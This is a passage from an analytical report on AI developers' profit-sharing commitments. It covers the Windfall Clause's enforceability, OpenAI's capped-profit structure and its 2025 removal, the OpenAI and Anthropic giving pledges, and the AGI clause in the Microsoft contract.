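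Stockholders also generally have only three years to challenge a contract of this kind, starting when the company signs it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, stockholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, and the court rejected their argument that each year of performance was a fresh wrong. If the windfall arrived a decade after a firm signed, its stockholders would probably be too late to challenge the contract.

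Directors might therefore act lawfully by signing the clause and then breach their duties by paying, an odd possibility that the report discusses in a footnote. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts should reject that result, since directors often make decisions that are sensible at the time and turn out to be expensive.

The argument depends on the windfall being unlikely when the firm signs. That was easy to claim in 2020, but a company that now tells investors it is close to AGI would find it awkward to tell a court that enormous profits are unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic need the argument less than an ordinary corporation does, however, because both are public benefit corporations, so American law is unlikely to stop either from signing.

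### Rivals that do not sign

A firm that signs might lose investors to one that doesn't. An investment that earns 20% before tax leaves 15% after a corporate tax of 25%. If the firm must first give away 20% of the profit, the investor gets 12%. The more public-spirited company could then lose the race because of its promise.

O'Keefe and colleagues' best answer to this objection was to pay the distributor in shares instead of cash. The firm could then raise new money by selling preferred shares, whose owners would collect their part of the profits before the distributor collected anything. This protects new investors at the expense of the people the clause is meant to benefit. They conceded that if a clause could not avoid giving firms bad incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

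A second difficulty is that the firms most likely to earn a windfall have the most to lose by signing. The report's answer is that they get the goodwill immediately and pay much later, if at all. They might also face heavy taxes or expropriation if they kept everything. There is an old precedent for that fear. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from mining uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. (The governor turned it down, because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.)

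Bova and colleagues tested these incentives in their mathematical model. They took an existing model in which competing firms face strong pressure to deploy transformative AI before it is safe, and let the firms join a Windfall Clause. They found that firms usually benefited from joining, and that they joined more often when the competition was more dangerous.

A likely explanation is that the clause makes winning less valuable, so a firm and its rivals all gain less by skipping safety work. Each firm gives up some profit it might never have earned in return for a lower risk of a disaster that would hurt all of them. That exchange is worth more when the risk is high, even though a firm in a dangerous race also has more reason to fear handicapping itself. In the race model behind OpenAI's pledge, the clause would narrow the gap between winning and losing.

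The clause reduces the pressure to race only if each firm believes the others would pay. A firm that expects a rival to break the promise will assume that the rival has as much to gain from winning as it did before the clause. Whether a contract could make the promise credible is a legal question.

### Whether a court could make a firm pay

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by John Bridge, then a law student, gives a discouraging account of the remedies available under English law. An English court normally awards damages for the loss caused by a breach of contract, but only if that loss was reasonably likely when the parties signed. It awards nothing for a lost opportunity that it considers "remote speculation".

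A developer could break the agreement just before its breakthrough, perhaps by selling its unfinished technology to a company that never signed. The distributor would then have to persuade a judge that the developer had been about to earn more than 1% of world output. That claim may sound absurd until shortly before it comes true, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. English courts grant these orders at their discretion and usually refuse when money would be an adequate remedy. They will not grant one if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise. They also will not force a developer to break a second contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so a sale to such a buyer could block the remedy.

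Bridge concludes that a developer will often save money by refusing to pay. If the firm that owes $250.8 billion sees a 40% chance that a court will order full payment, and expects to spend $1 billion on lawyers, refusing has an expected cost of about $101 billion. From a purely financial standpoint, the firm should pay voluntarily only if it is almost certain to lose in court.

His proposed repairs all have drawbacks:

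- The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, so that the developer cannot later call it speculation. Bridge thinks a court would more likely than not strike this out as a penalty, because the damages would look wildly out of proportion.
- A panel of experts could set the damages instead of a judge, but the developer would press for experts who doubted that AI would advance quickly.
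- The developer could promise a special class of shares instead of cash. Courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that money cannot replace, so this seems the most promising of the three.

The clause is hardest to enforce before the windfall arrives. Once a firm has earned the profit, the sum it owes can be calculated from its accounts and the clause's profit brackets, and English courts generally enforce a fixed debt without requiring the creditor to prove a speculative loss. A firm might still gamble on years of litigation, but its case would be much weaker. The drafters should therefore worry most about a sale or restructuring when insiders can already see a windfall coming that judges cannot yet see.

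Bridge expected similar difficulties in other common-law countries but wasn't sure. In *New Sequence*, he announced a series of studies of the clause in key jurisdictions, but he shelved the series in 2023.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that a firm that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might outspend the distributor in court or corrupt the people enforcing the law. They suggested making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm win the case. Neither measure would help much if the courts had lost their independence.

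### Profits that end up somewhere else

A firm could try to move its windfall to a subsidiary or parent company that never signed, but the contract can guard against this fairly well. It can bind the parent and count the profits of every company in the group, and accounting rules already require a parent to include its majority-owned subsidiaries in its results. The firm also cannot avoid the payment by quickly distributing the money as dividends, because dividends must come from what is left after it has accounted for its debts.

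Selling the technology outright is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. Shareholders would lose by selling the technology for less than it is worth to the firm, so the clause should collect at least as much from a sale as it would have otherwise.

This works if everyone knows what the technology is worth. But when success is uncertain, the price will reflect the chance of failure. A developer might accept $1 trillion for technology that could fail or could earn many trillions. Under the illustrative brackets, it would pay only $8.8 billion on the sale, because the price falls below the 20% bracket. If the technology then succeeded, the buyer would owe nothing. A clause could prevent this by letting the developer sell only to buyers who accept the same obligation, though that would probably lower the price and make firms less willing to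 sign.

### Why not tax the profits

A tax applies to every firm in a country, including those that would never sign a voluntary contract. A legislature also has a better claim than a company to decide how much the public should receive. O'Keefe and colleagues agree with much of this and say the clause could not stop a government from taxing the windfall.

They argued for the clause because they doubted that any government would soon tax AI profits and send the money abroad. Only a few countries are likely to host a firm with a windfall, and a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, whereas a distributor could spend the money anywhere. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on ways to share both the control and the benefits of AI, similarly treats the clause as a compromise in case taxes fall short.

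The clause and taxation could conflict in practice. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an advantage for firms that a government may be less likely to tax a company that has promised to share. The public would lose out if that promise proved unenforceable. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest letting a well-designed global tax replace payments under the clause, with an independent body deciding when a tax is good enough. Preferring a tax seems right, because the clause makes most sense as insurance against governments failing to act and would do harm if it gave them a reason not to act.

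Neither a tax nor the clause would give the public any control over the AI itself. The report deliberately leaves that question aside.

### What happened to the proposal

No AI developer has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI chose to cap its investors' returns instead, before the full report on the clause came out.

A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust has since taken its name from the proposal. It has worked mainly on public policy, including an online atlas of measures that governments could take if AI displaced workers or concentrated wealth. No developer has signed a windfall clause, so the trust has no windfall profits to distribute.

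OpenAI and Anthropic have instead made giving pledges based on the value of their shares. These could produce large sums much sooner than the Windfall Clause, because a company can be worth a trillion dollars without making any profit. They differ from the proposal, and from each other, in who can insist on payment:

| | What binds the giver | Who picks the recipients | What makes the amount grow |
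|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposed) | A contract with the distributor | The distributor | Profit relative to world output |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity law protects its assets, but its spending targets are its own | The Foundation | The value of its stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic's co-founders | A personal promise | The co-founders | The value of their shares |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | A company commitment that needed stockholder approval | Anthropic, through a company it owns | The share price, plus extra shares if the board agrees |

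### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, began 2025 with about $14 million. At the end of the year it reported assets of about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States. The increase came from the October 2025 recapitalization. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which reposts a New York Times article, breaks the total into $140.2 billion of equity in the for-profit company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares.

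Its giving has been small by comparison. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit company, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is roughly 0.025% of the nonprofit's year-end assets, though for most of that year it did not yet hold the stake in its current form.

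The pledges are much larger. In October 2025 the Foundation promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and AI resilience, its term for making AI safer and preparing society for the risks. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion within the year for areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend.

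Some of the money now has named recipients. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers can use freely. Two weeks later, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 American nonprofits that would share $50 million to spend as they chose. The two announcements cover about $175 million of the $1 billion. The Foundation's tax filing for 2026 will show how much it paid.

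Charity law protects the Foundation's stake, which makes it a firmer commitment than a company's promise to donate later. But the targets of $1 billion and $25 billion are only announcements, and no contract lets the public demand the money. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which for $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not classed as a private foundation, so it is exempt from that minimum.

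The Foundation also chooses who receives the money. Jacob Trefethen, who came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, runs its health programme, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on AI resilience. In 2025 a temporary commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta advised the nonprofit, which did not have to follow the advice. The Foundation has expertise and a great deal of money, but nobody outside OpenAI's institutions has a vote on how to spend it.

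On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is more generous than the Windfall Clause. It entitles the Foundation to 26% of whatever OpenAI pays to shareholders, starting with the first dollar. Before tax, the illustrative clause would not take 26% of a firm's total profit until that profit reached about 13% of world output, or $16 trillion a year. The stake is somewhat less generous than this comparison suggests, because OpenAI need not pay dividends and new share issues can shrink the Foundation's percentage. The Foundation can sell shares to raise cash, but it then gives up the future profits on them.

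Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that financial reports cover only part of what OpenAI owes the public. He thought it was equally important whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as its founders intended, which grants can't settle.

### The Anthropic founders' 80%

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, which carries a Reuters report, says 80% of their equity. The two amounts are probably close for now, since most of the founders' wealth is likely to be in Anthropic shares, but they could differ more if the founders sold those shares and invested elsewhere.

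The pledge is a personal promise, so the founders can choose the recipients and the timing. They can also back out until they give the shares to a charity or sign an agreement that a charity can enforce, though doing so could damage their reputations.

Anthropic also matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, and about half of employees take part. Together with the new company fund, these promises cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. Most of that 20% therefore comes from the founders, employees and matching scheme rather than the fund.

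### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The plan needed stockholder approval, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The Swedish report *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, from Dagens PS, put the stake at $48 billion, based on the company's valuation in May. Anthropic said the fund might give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI. It ruled out lobbying and political donations.

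This pledge is the closest of the three to the Windfall Clause, because the share given away can rise as the company succeeds. For every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the fund can receive another 2% of the shares. O'Keefe and colleagues considered market value an especially promising measure, since a company can't easily push its own value down without angering its shareholders. They worried that a firm might owe cash before it had made any profit, but Anthropic avoids this by giving shares.

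It is unclear how steeply the fund's stake would rise. If each step is 50% higher than the last, Anthropic would pass five steps by the time its value reached ten times the baseline, and the fund's stake would be 15%. If each step instead adds half of the original baseline, the company would pass 18 steps by that point, and the stake would be 41%. Anthropic did not disclose the baseline when it announced the fund, but promised to publish the valuation thresholds later.

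The board can also decline to add the extra shares, so a higher valuation does not oblige Anthropic to give more than the first 5%. Under the Windfall Clause, an independent distributor could sue a firm that refused to pay. Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so by default Anthropic will control the body with the best claim to enforce its promise. It could still give the fund an independent board or transfer the shares to a separate charity, and it said it would publish the governance terms in the following months.

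## OpenAI's cap on investors' profits

OpenAI had already made a more ambitious promise than any of these pledges. In 2019 it limited how much its investors could earn and left everything above the limit to its nonprofit. The limit lasted a little over six and a half years.

### Why a nonprofit set up a company

OpenAI spent its first three years as a research nonprofit funded by donations. Its researchers found that the most impressive AI systems needed enormous computing power as well as better algorithms, and they decided to expand much faster than planned. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and AI supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Donors rarely give that much, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. An ordinary company could raise the money, but its directors would have to run it for the stockholders.

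On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a compromise, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners have a financial stake but do not manage it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The partnership employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at once, and those members could not vote on payouts or on other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed paperwork accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The warnings appeared in large purple boxes. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman,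 who sat on the nonprofit's board.

### The order of payment

OpenAI LP would pay investors and employees first, each up to a cap, and everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. According to Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, the cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion.

Suppose this investor holds the only capped claim. If OpenAI distributes $600 million in total, the investor takes all of it. If OpenAI distributes $3 billion, the investor takes $1 billion and the nonprofit takes $2 billion. At $50 billion, the investor still takes $1 billion, and the nonprofit takes $49 billion, or 98%.

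Under OpenAI's cap, the nonprofit's share of profit went from nothing to everything once investors had received their capped return, whereas the illustrative Windfall Clause never takes more than half of any slice of profit. An investor who had reached the cap would have no financial reason to press OpenAI for more growth. In a hypothetical that Willison quoted in November 2023, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board handing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to work for humanity. Because the nonprofit was paid last, it would make money only if OpenAI became enormously successful.

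OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Because the caps differed, investors held claims on different parts of OpenAI's future profits (Levine 2025, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*).

Microsoft was not part of the first round but became the largest of these investors. In a January 2023 memo, it projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. The projection became public in May 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, and GeekWire reported it from the courtroom. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same figures.

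Microsoft's place in the order of payment is less certain. *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts early investors and employees first, Microsoft second and the nonprofit last. According to the technology writer Siegler, Microsoft had rights to 75% of profits until it recovered its investment and 49% after that. Both accounts could be right if the early investors' claims were small, but OpenAI never published the full order.

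### Whether a cap of 100 times could matter

The hundredfold cap was immediately ridiculed. TechCrunch wrote in March 2019 that the structure could look "limited" in name only. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared a hundredfold return with the returns on very successful early investments. A cap that high limits only profits that most investors never make.

OpenAI defended the multiple as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Its first investors were backing a laboratory with no products and could easily have lost everything. OpenAI also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so the cap would then limit their returns.

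Investors soon looked much closer to the cap. Sacra estimated that the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $1 billion, so their stakes had grown 86-fold on paper when Thrive Capital, another investor, planned to buy shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Khosla's $50 million would have become $4.3 billion, against a cap of $5 billion. This estimate is rough because it ignores dilution from new shares. OpenAI's valuation then reached $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion the following spring. By the same rough measure, even an investor who had bought in at $3 billion would have reached the cap by then.

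The critics of 2019 had therefore underestimated how fast OpenAI would grow. Within about five years, the cap threatened to cost OpenAI's first investors substantial profits, which tested the company's commitment to it.

### What the cap bound, and who could loosen it

The cap limited how much investors could take out of OpenAI, but not what the company could do to earn the money. OpenAI could still raise prices, pay very high salaries or launch products early. It could also spend all its revenue on growth, leaving no profits for anyone, including the nonprofit.

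OpenAI could easily enforce the cap against an investor by refusing to pay more than the contract allowed, but it was much harder to stop OpenAI from agreeing to raise the cap. Investors would gladly accept a higher cap. The nonprofit stood to lose from it, but the nonprofit's board also ran the company and needed to raise money. OpenAI's own board could release it from its promise, whereas only an outsider could release the buyer in Schelling's house sale from his bet.

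The public was supposed to benefit from the excess profits but had no say. Its main protection was that state attorneys general could object if the board gave away charitable assets. OpenAI had also warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", though it said it remained committed to the mission "legally and personally".

Secrecy made loosening easier, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. After the first-round figure it did not disclose the later caps, the total it owed or how employees' caps worked. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* suggests that OpenAI was really a company that tended to negotiate caps with investors, and that "capped-profit company" was too generous a name. People outside the company still gave the cap weight. Musk testified that he had not objected to the investments of 2019 and 2021 because returns were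 capped, as The Mendocino Voice reported. (He had a lawsuit to win, so he had an interest in remembering it that way.)

### How OpenAI loosened the cap and then removed it

The first known change dates from 2023, when The Information and The Economist reported that investors' caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce the change. A footnote in the Microsoft memo later supported the reports, at least for Microsoft, by applying the 20% annual increase to its $92 billion. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, adds that the amount would also rise with inflation and that the increases would continue until Microsoft had received its target return.

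At 20% a year, $92 billion becomes $191 billion after four increases and about $570 billion after ten. These terms made the cap more like a high-interest loan. It limited investors' returns only if OpenAI paid them off quickly, but OpenAI was spending its money on growth.

The second change came in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would reportedly turn the investment into debt unless the company changed its structure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion, with part of that money also conditional on restructuring. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors could reportedly claw back $26.6 billion, plus interest.

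These terms were also a commitment device, and they pushed OpenAI to drop the earlier one. After October 2024, OpenAI might have to repay billions of dollars it wanted to spend if it kept its old structure. Its leaders could then truthfully tell regulators that the company needed to restructure, although they had created that need by agreeing to the terms.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure with one in which everyone holds ordinary stock. It said the old structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called the new arrangement easier to understand and said more capital would help OpenAI make acquisitions.

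The argument about competition is weaker than it sounds. If several companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to earn profits above the cap, so the cap costs investors less and OpenAI has less reason to remove it. Obsolete made a similar point about investors, who had reportedly pushed to end the caps, probably because they thought the caps might bind. OpenAI has a better argument about competition for capital. Anthropic and xAI offered investors uncapped shares, so even a small chance of hitting a cap made OpenAI's shares less attractive. A company that signed a Windfall Clause alone would face the same problem.

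That argument supports uncapped shares for new investors, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also lifted the caps on money it had already received. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), early investors such as Khosla Ventures and Peter Thiel stood to gain more from the change than SoftBank, which had bought in at a much higher price. The early investors had already taken their risk on terms they had accepted. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to restructure, and Microsoft had little reason to give up a growing claim of $92 billion for nothing.

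OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025 and turned the capped interests into ordinary shares. Under the definitions used in this report, OpenAI weakened the cap in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025.

### What the nonprofit exchanged

Before the exchange, the nonprofit owned whatever was left after OpenAI had paid everyone else up to their caps. Afterwards it owned about 26% of the company. Which is worth more depends on two quantities:

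- *V* is the total value that OpenAI eventually has available for everyone with a financial claim on it.
- *C* is the total that OpenAI would have owed to everyone except the nonprofit under the caps.

The nonprofit's old claim was worth *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. Its new stake is worth 0.26 × *V*. The two are equal when *V* = *C* / 0.74. Above that value, the nonprofit would have done better under the cap.

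If *C* were $1 trillion, the break-even value would be about $1.35 trillion. The $1 trillion is an assumption, because OpenAI has never published the total. The best public evidence comes from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk. Luciano-Adams reports him saying that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every capped claim in full.

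About $6 billion of this belonged to the nonprofit, because the agreement valued the technology it had contributed at $60.8 million and gave it a return of 100 times that. Subtracting this share leaves a *C* of about $269 billion and a break-even of about $363 billion, well below OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in the recapitalization. The true *C* was probably higher by October 2025, since Schizer's total left out the annual increases and OpenAI had raised much more money since 2023.

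| Value of OpenAI (*V*) | Old claim if *C* is $269 billion | Old claim if *C* is $1 trillion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

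The nonprofit gave up most of its claim on the returns from an extraordinary success in exchange for a share of the returns from a more modest one. This trade protects the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary technology company, but the public loses the most if OpenAI builds AGI and earns the profits that the cap was designed for.

The old claim could be worth more than 26% of the company even when OpenAI's expected value was below the break-even. Suppose *C* is $1 trillion, and OpenAI has a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth $200 billion. Its expected value is $1.18 trillion, which is below the break-even. But the old claim has an expected value of $900 billion (a 10% chance of $9 trillion), while 26% of the company has an expected value of only $307 billion. Great uncertainty made the old claim more valuable because it gained from every dollar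 above the cap and lost nothing more once OpenAI's value fell below the cap.

### Waiting for the money, and raising more

The old claim was worth less because of the delay. The nonprofit was last in line and might have waited decades to be paid, whereas it can sell shares much sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 trillion due in 20 years is worth only about $149 billion today.

The increases of 20% a year made waiting even more expensive for the nonprofit. Suppose that OpenAI is worth $500 billion and grows by 10% a year, while unpaid claims held by everyone except the nonprofit start at $269 billion and all grow by 20% a year. After about seven years, the claims would exceed the company's value, and paying them in full would leave the nonprofit with nothing. By making the 2023 change, OpenAI may therefore have already given away much of what critics later accused it of giving away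 in 2025.

New investment reduces the nonprofit's share under either structure. If OpenAI had kept the caps and raised $40 billion with returns capped at five times the investment, it would have added $200 billion to *C*. Under the new structure, new shares dilute the Foundation's 26% stake. Microsoft's stake has already been diluted this way. OpenAI put it at roughly 27% after the recapitalization, but at 32.5% before counting recent funding rounds. Similar dilution would reduce the Foundation's stake to about 21.6%.

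The strongest financial case for removing the cap is that investment should also make the company more valuable. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in court that OpenAI's growth in value had benefited the nonprofit too. But that growth has to be large to make up for what the nonprofit gave up. If *C* is $1 trillion and OpenAI would have been worth $2 trillion with the cap, the nonprofit's old claim would have paid $1 trillion. For 26% to be worth as much, OpenAI has to reach about $3.85 trillion without the cap. The exchange looks much better if the cap would have stopped OpenAI from raising enough money to compete at all.

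### Estimates of what the nonprofit gave up

The harshest estimate comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He put the transfer to investors at more than $250 billion and thought one could argue for over $500 billion. He also cited Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion, which is close to Schizer's figure, but Mowshowitz suspected Levine's number was too low.

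The larger of Mowshowitz's two numbers must be too high if OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Even if the nonprofit had owned all of OpenAI, exchanging that for a $130 billion stake would have cost it $370 billion. He first believed the $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's share, and later corrected this. The larger number makes more sense if OpenAI goes public at $1 trillion, the possibility he had in mind. With a *C* of $269 billion, the nonprofit would then lose about $471 billion.

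A loss of $250 billion at the October 2025 valuation is possible only if everyone else's capped claims were worth less than $120 billion at the time. They may have been, because a claim that OpenAI might never pay in full is worth less than its face value.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, gave a wider range of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and pointed out that Greg Brockman had once promised to return "all but a fraction" of the money to the world. The journalist Garrison Lovely used an economist's projections for AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, and Microsoft's cap would have limited it to less than 1% of that. Zvi, who quotes both, calls Lovely's calculation "deeply silly", partly because the money would be worth less and less as it piled up. This is the wrong way to value a charity's assets, but OpenAI raised money on the hope of outcomes on that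 scale.

OpenAI's defenders use a different baseline. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and three other campaigners, compares the stages of the deal. News reports put the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2% in 2023, and a proposal reported in January 2025 would have given it about $30 billion. By September OpenAI was promising more than $100 billion, which Taylor said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in the world. The final deal gave the nonprofit a 26% stake.

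The outcome looks very good compared with the 2% stake or the $30 billion proposal, but the 2% excludes the most valuable thing the nonprofit owned, its right to everything above the caps. The figure may have come from the nonprofit's own capped claim, which Schizer's testimony put at $6.08 billion, or 2.2% of the $275 billion total.

OpenAI also answers that the Foundation gets its money sooner and will receive more shares if the company does extremely well. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". That is an advantage if the money is most useful for preparing society for AGI. OpenAI announced the Foundation's $25 billion giving pledge at the same time. Fortune (2025) described the pledge as an attempt to dampen the objection that charitable profits were going to investors.

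The extra shares depend on OpenAI's share price rising more than tenfold after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares there would be. The Foundation later valued its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, far too little to close a gap of hundreds of billions. Hedley and colleagues also worry that the target gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution. The old structure had the same fault, perhaps more severely, because it paid the nonprofit almost nothing until OpenAI was hugely profitable.

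Not For Private Gain concluded that the exchange would be acceptable if the stake and the extra shares together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown its investors. The campaigners thought this was unlikely. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing those projections, the old caps and the terms for the extra shares.

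## The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft capped the profit Microsoft could take out of OpenAI and also limited which technology it could use. Microsoft could license OpenAI systems that fell short of AGI and sell products built on them. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would decide what to do with it, and Microsoft would have no right to it.

According to the AI news site The Decoder, the clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of the sole control of one profit-driven company. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article on the partnership's troubles in 2024, similarly describes its purpose as preventing commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities. A profit cap could not do this, because an investor that had reached its cap might still control the technology.

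### A limit that the other party wanted to remove

Members of the public could not sue over the Charter, but the AGI clause was part of a contract with Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, which also supplied OpenAI's computers. Microsoft could afford to contest a declaration of AGI and had strong reasons to do so. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" for core technology, GeekWire reported. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft outgrew it.) The contract also reportedly barred Microsoft from building AGI itself until 2030, so a declaration could have left it with neither OpenAI's AGI nor its own.

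The other party to a contract usually wants the promise kept. In Schelling's house sale, for example, the buyer would have to pay to be released from the promise. But OpenAI needed only Microsoft's consent to give up the AGI clause, and Microsoft would gain by agreeing.

That left OpenAI's own board as the only enforcer. OpenAI publicly described AGI as outside the existing licence. Nothing in that description required the board to declare AGI when it arrived, or stopped the board from selling Microsoft a new licence that covered AGI.

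### What counted as AGI

OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership that July, saying it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A system that did most office jobs cheaply and well, but was not a great mathematician, might meet the Charter's definition without meeting this one.

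Greg Brockman claimed an even broader freedom for OpenAI at the time. He told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse to license even pre-AGI systems if that conflicted with its mission. At first, the contract gave Microsoft only an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for one year, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit. The companies expanded Microsoft's rights in 2021 and 2023 to cover more of OpenAI's pre-AGI technology.

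By November 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website, "The board determines when we've attained AGI," as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. OpenAI used the Charter's definition of AGI there and added that such a system was excluded from Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and other commercial terms. The board was the nonprofit's, and it later included a director whom Nadella had suggested after Altman's brief dismissal.

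The contract reportedly used a very different test. In December 2024, The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors about its 2023 agreement with Microsoft. According to the key passage, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

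Most of that sum was due to Microsoft. The court's order lists Microsoft's profit limits as $20 billion for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for 2021 and $60 billion for 2023, a total of $92 billion. Under this definition, Microsoft would lose its rights only after OpenAI had systems capable of generating nearly all the profit Microsoft was due.

The order also applies the 20% annual increases only to the $60 billion. Microsoft's total would then reach about $156 billion after four increases, rather than $191 billion if all $92 billion grew. If the AGI threshold rose with these entitlements, the first increase alone, in January 2025, would have raised it by $12 billion.

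Profit is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it is a poor measure of the danger that the clause addressed. A laboratory could build a system capable of designing weapons and never sell it, or earn $100 billion from an office assistant that poses little danger. The reported wording also made the profit test much harder to check, because it required only the ability to generate the money. An accountant can confirm past profits, but OpenAI and Microsoft could easily disagree about what a new system might earn.

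On a strict reading, the trigger was years away. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The same article cites a source who claimed that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If the source is right, the exclusion was much narrower than OpenAI had told the public. OpenAI adopted the clause in 2019 and, if these reports are accurate, had weakened it by 2023.

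### The clause as a bargaining chip

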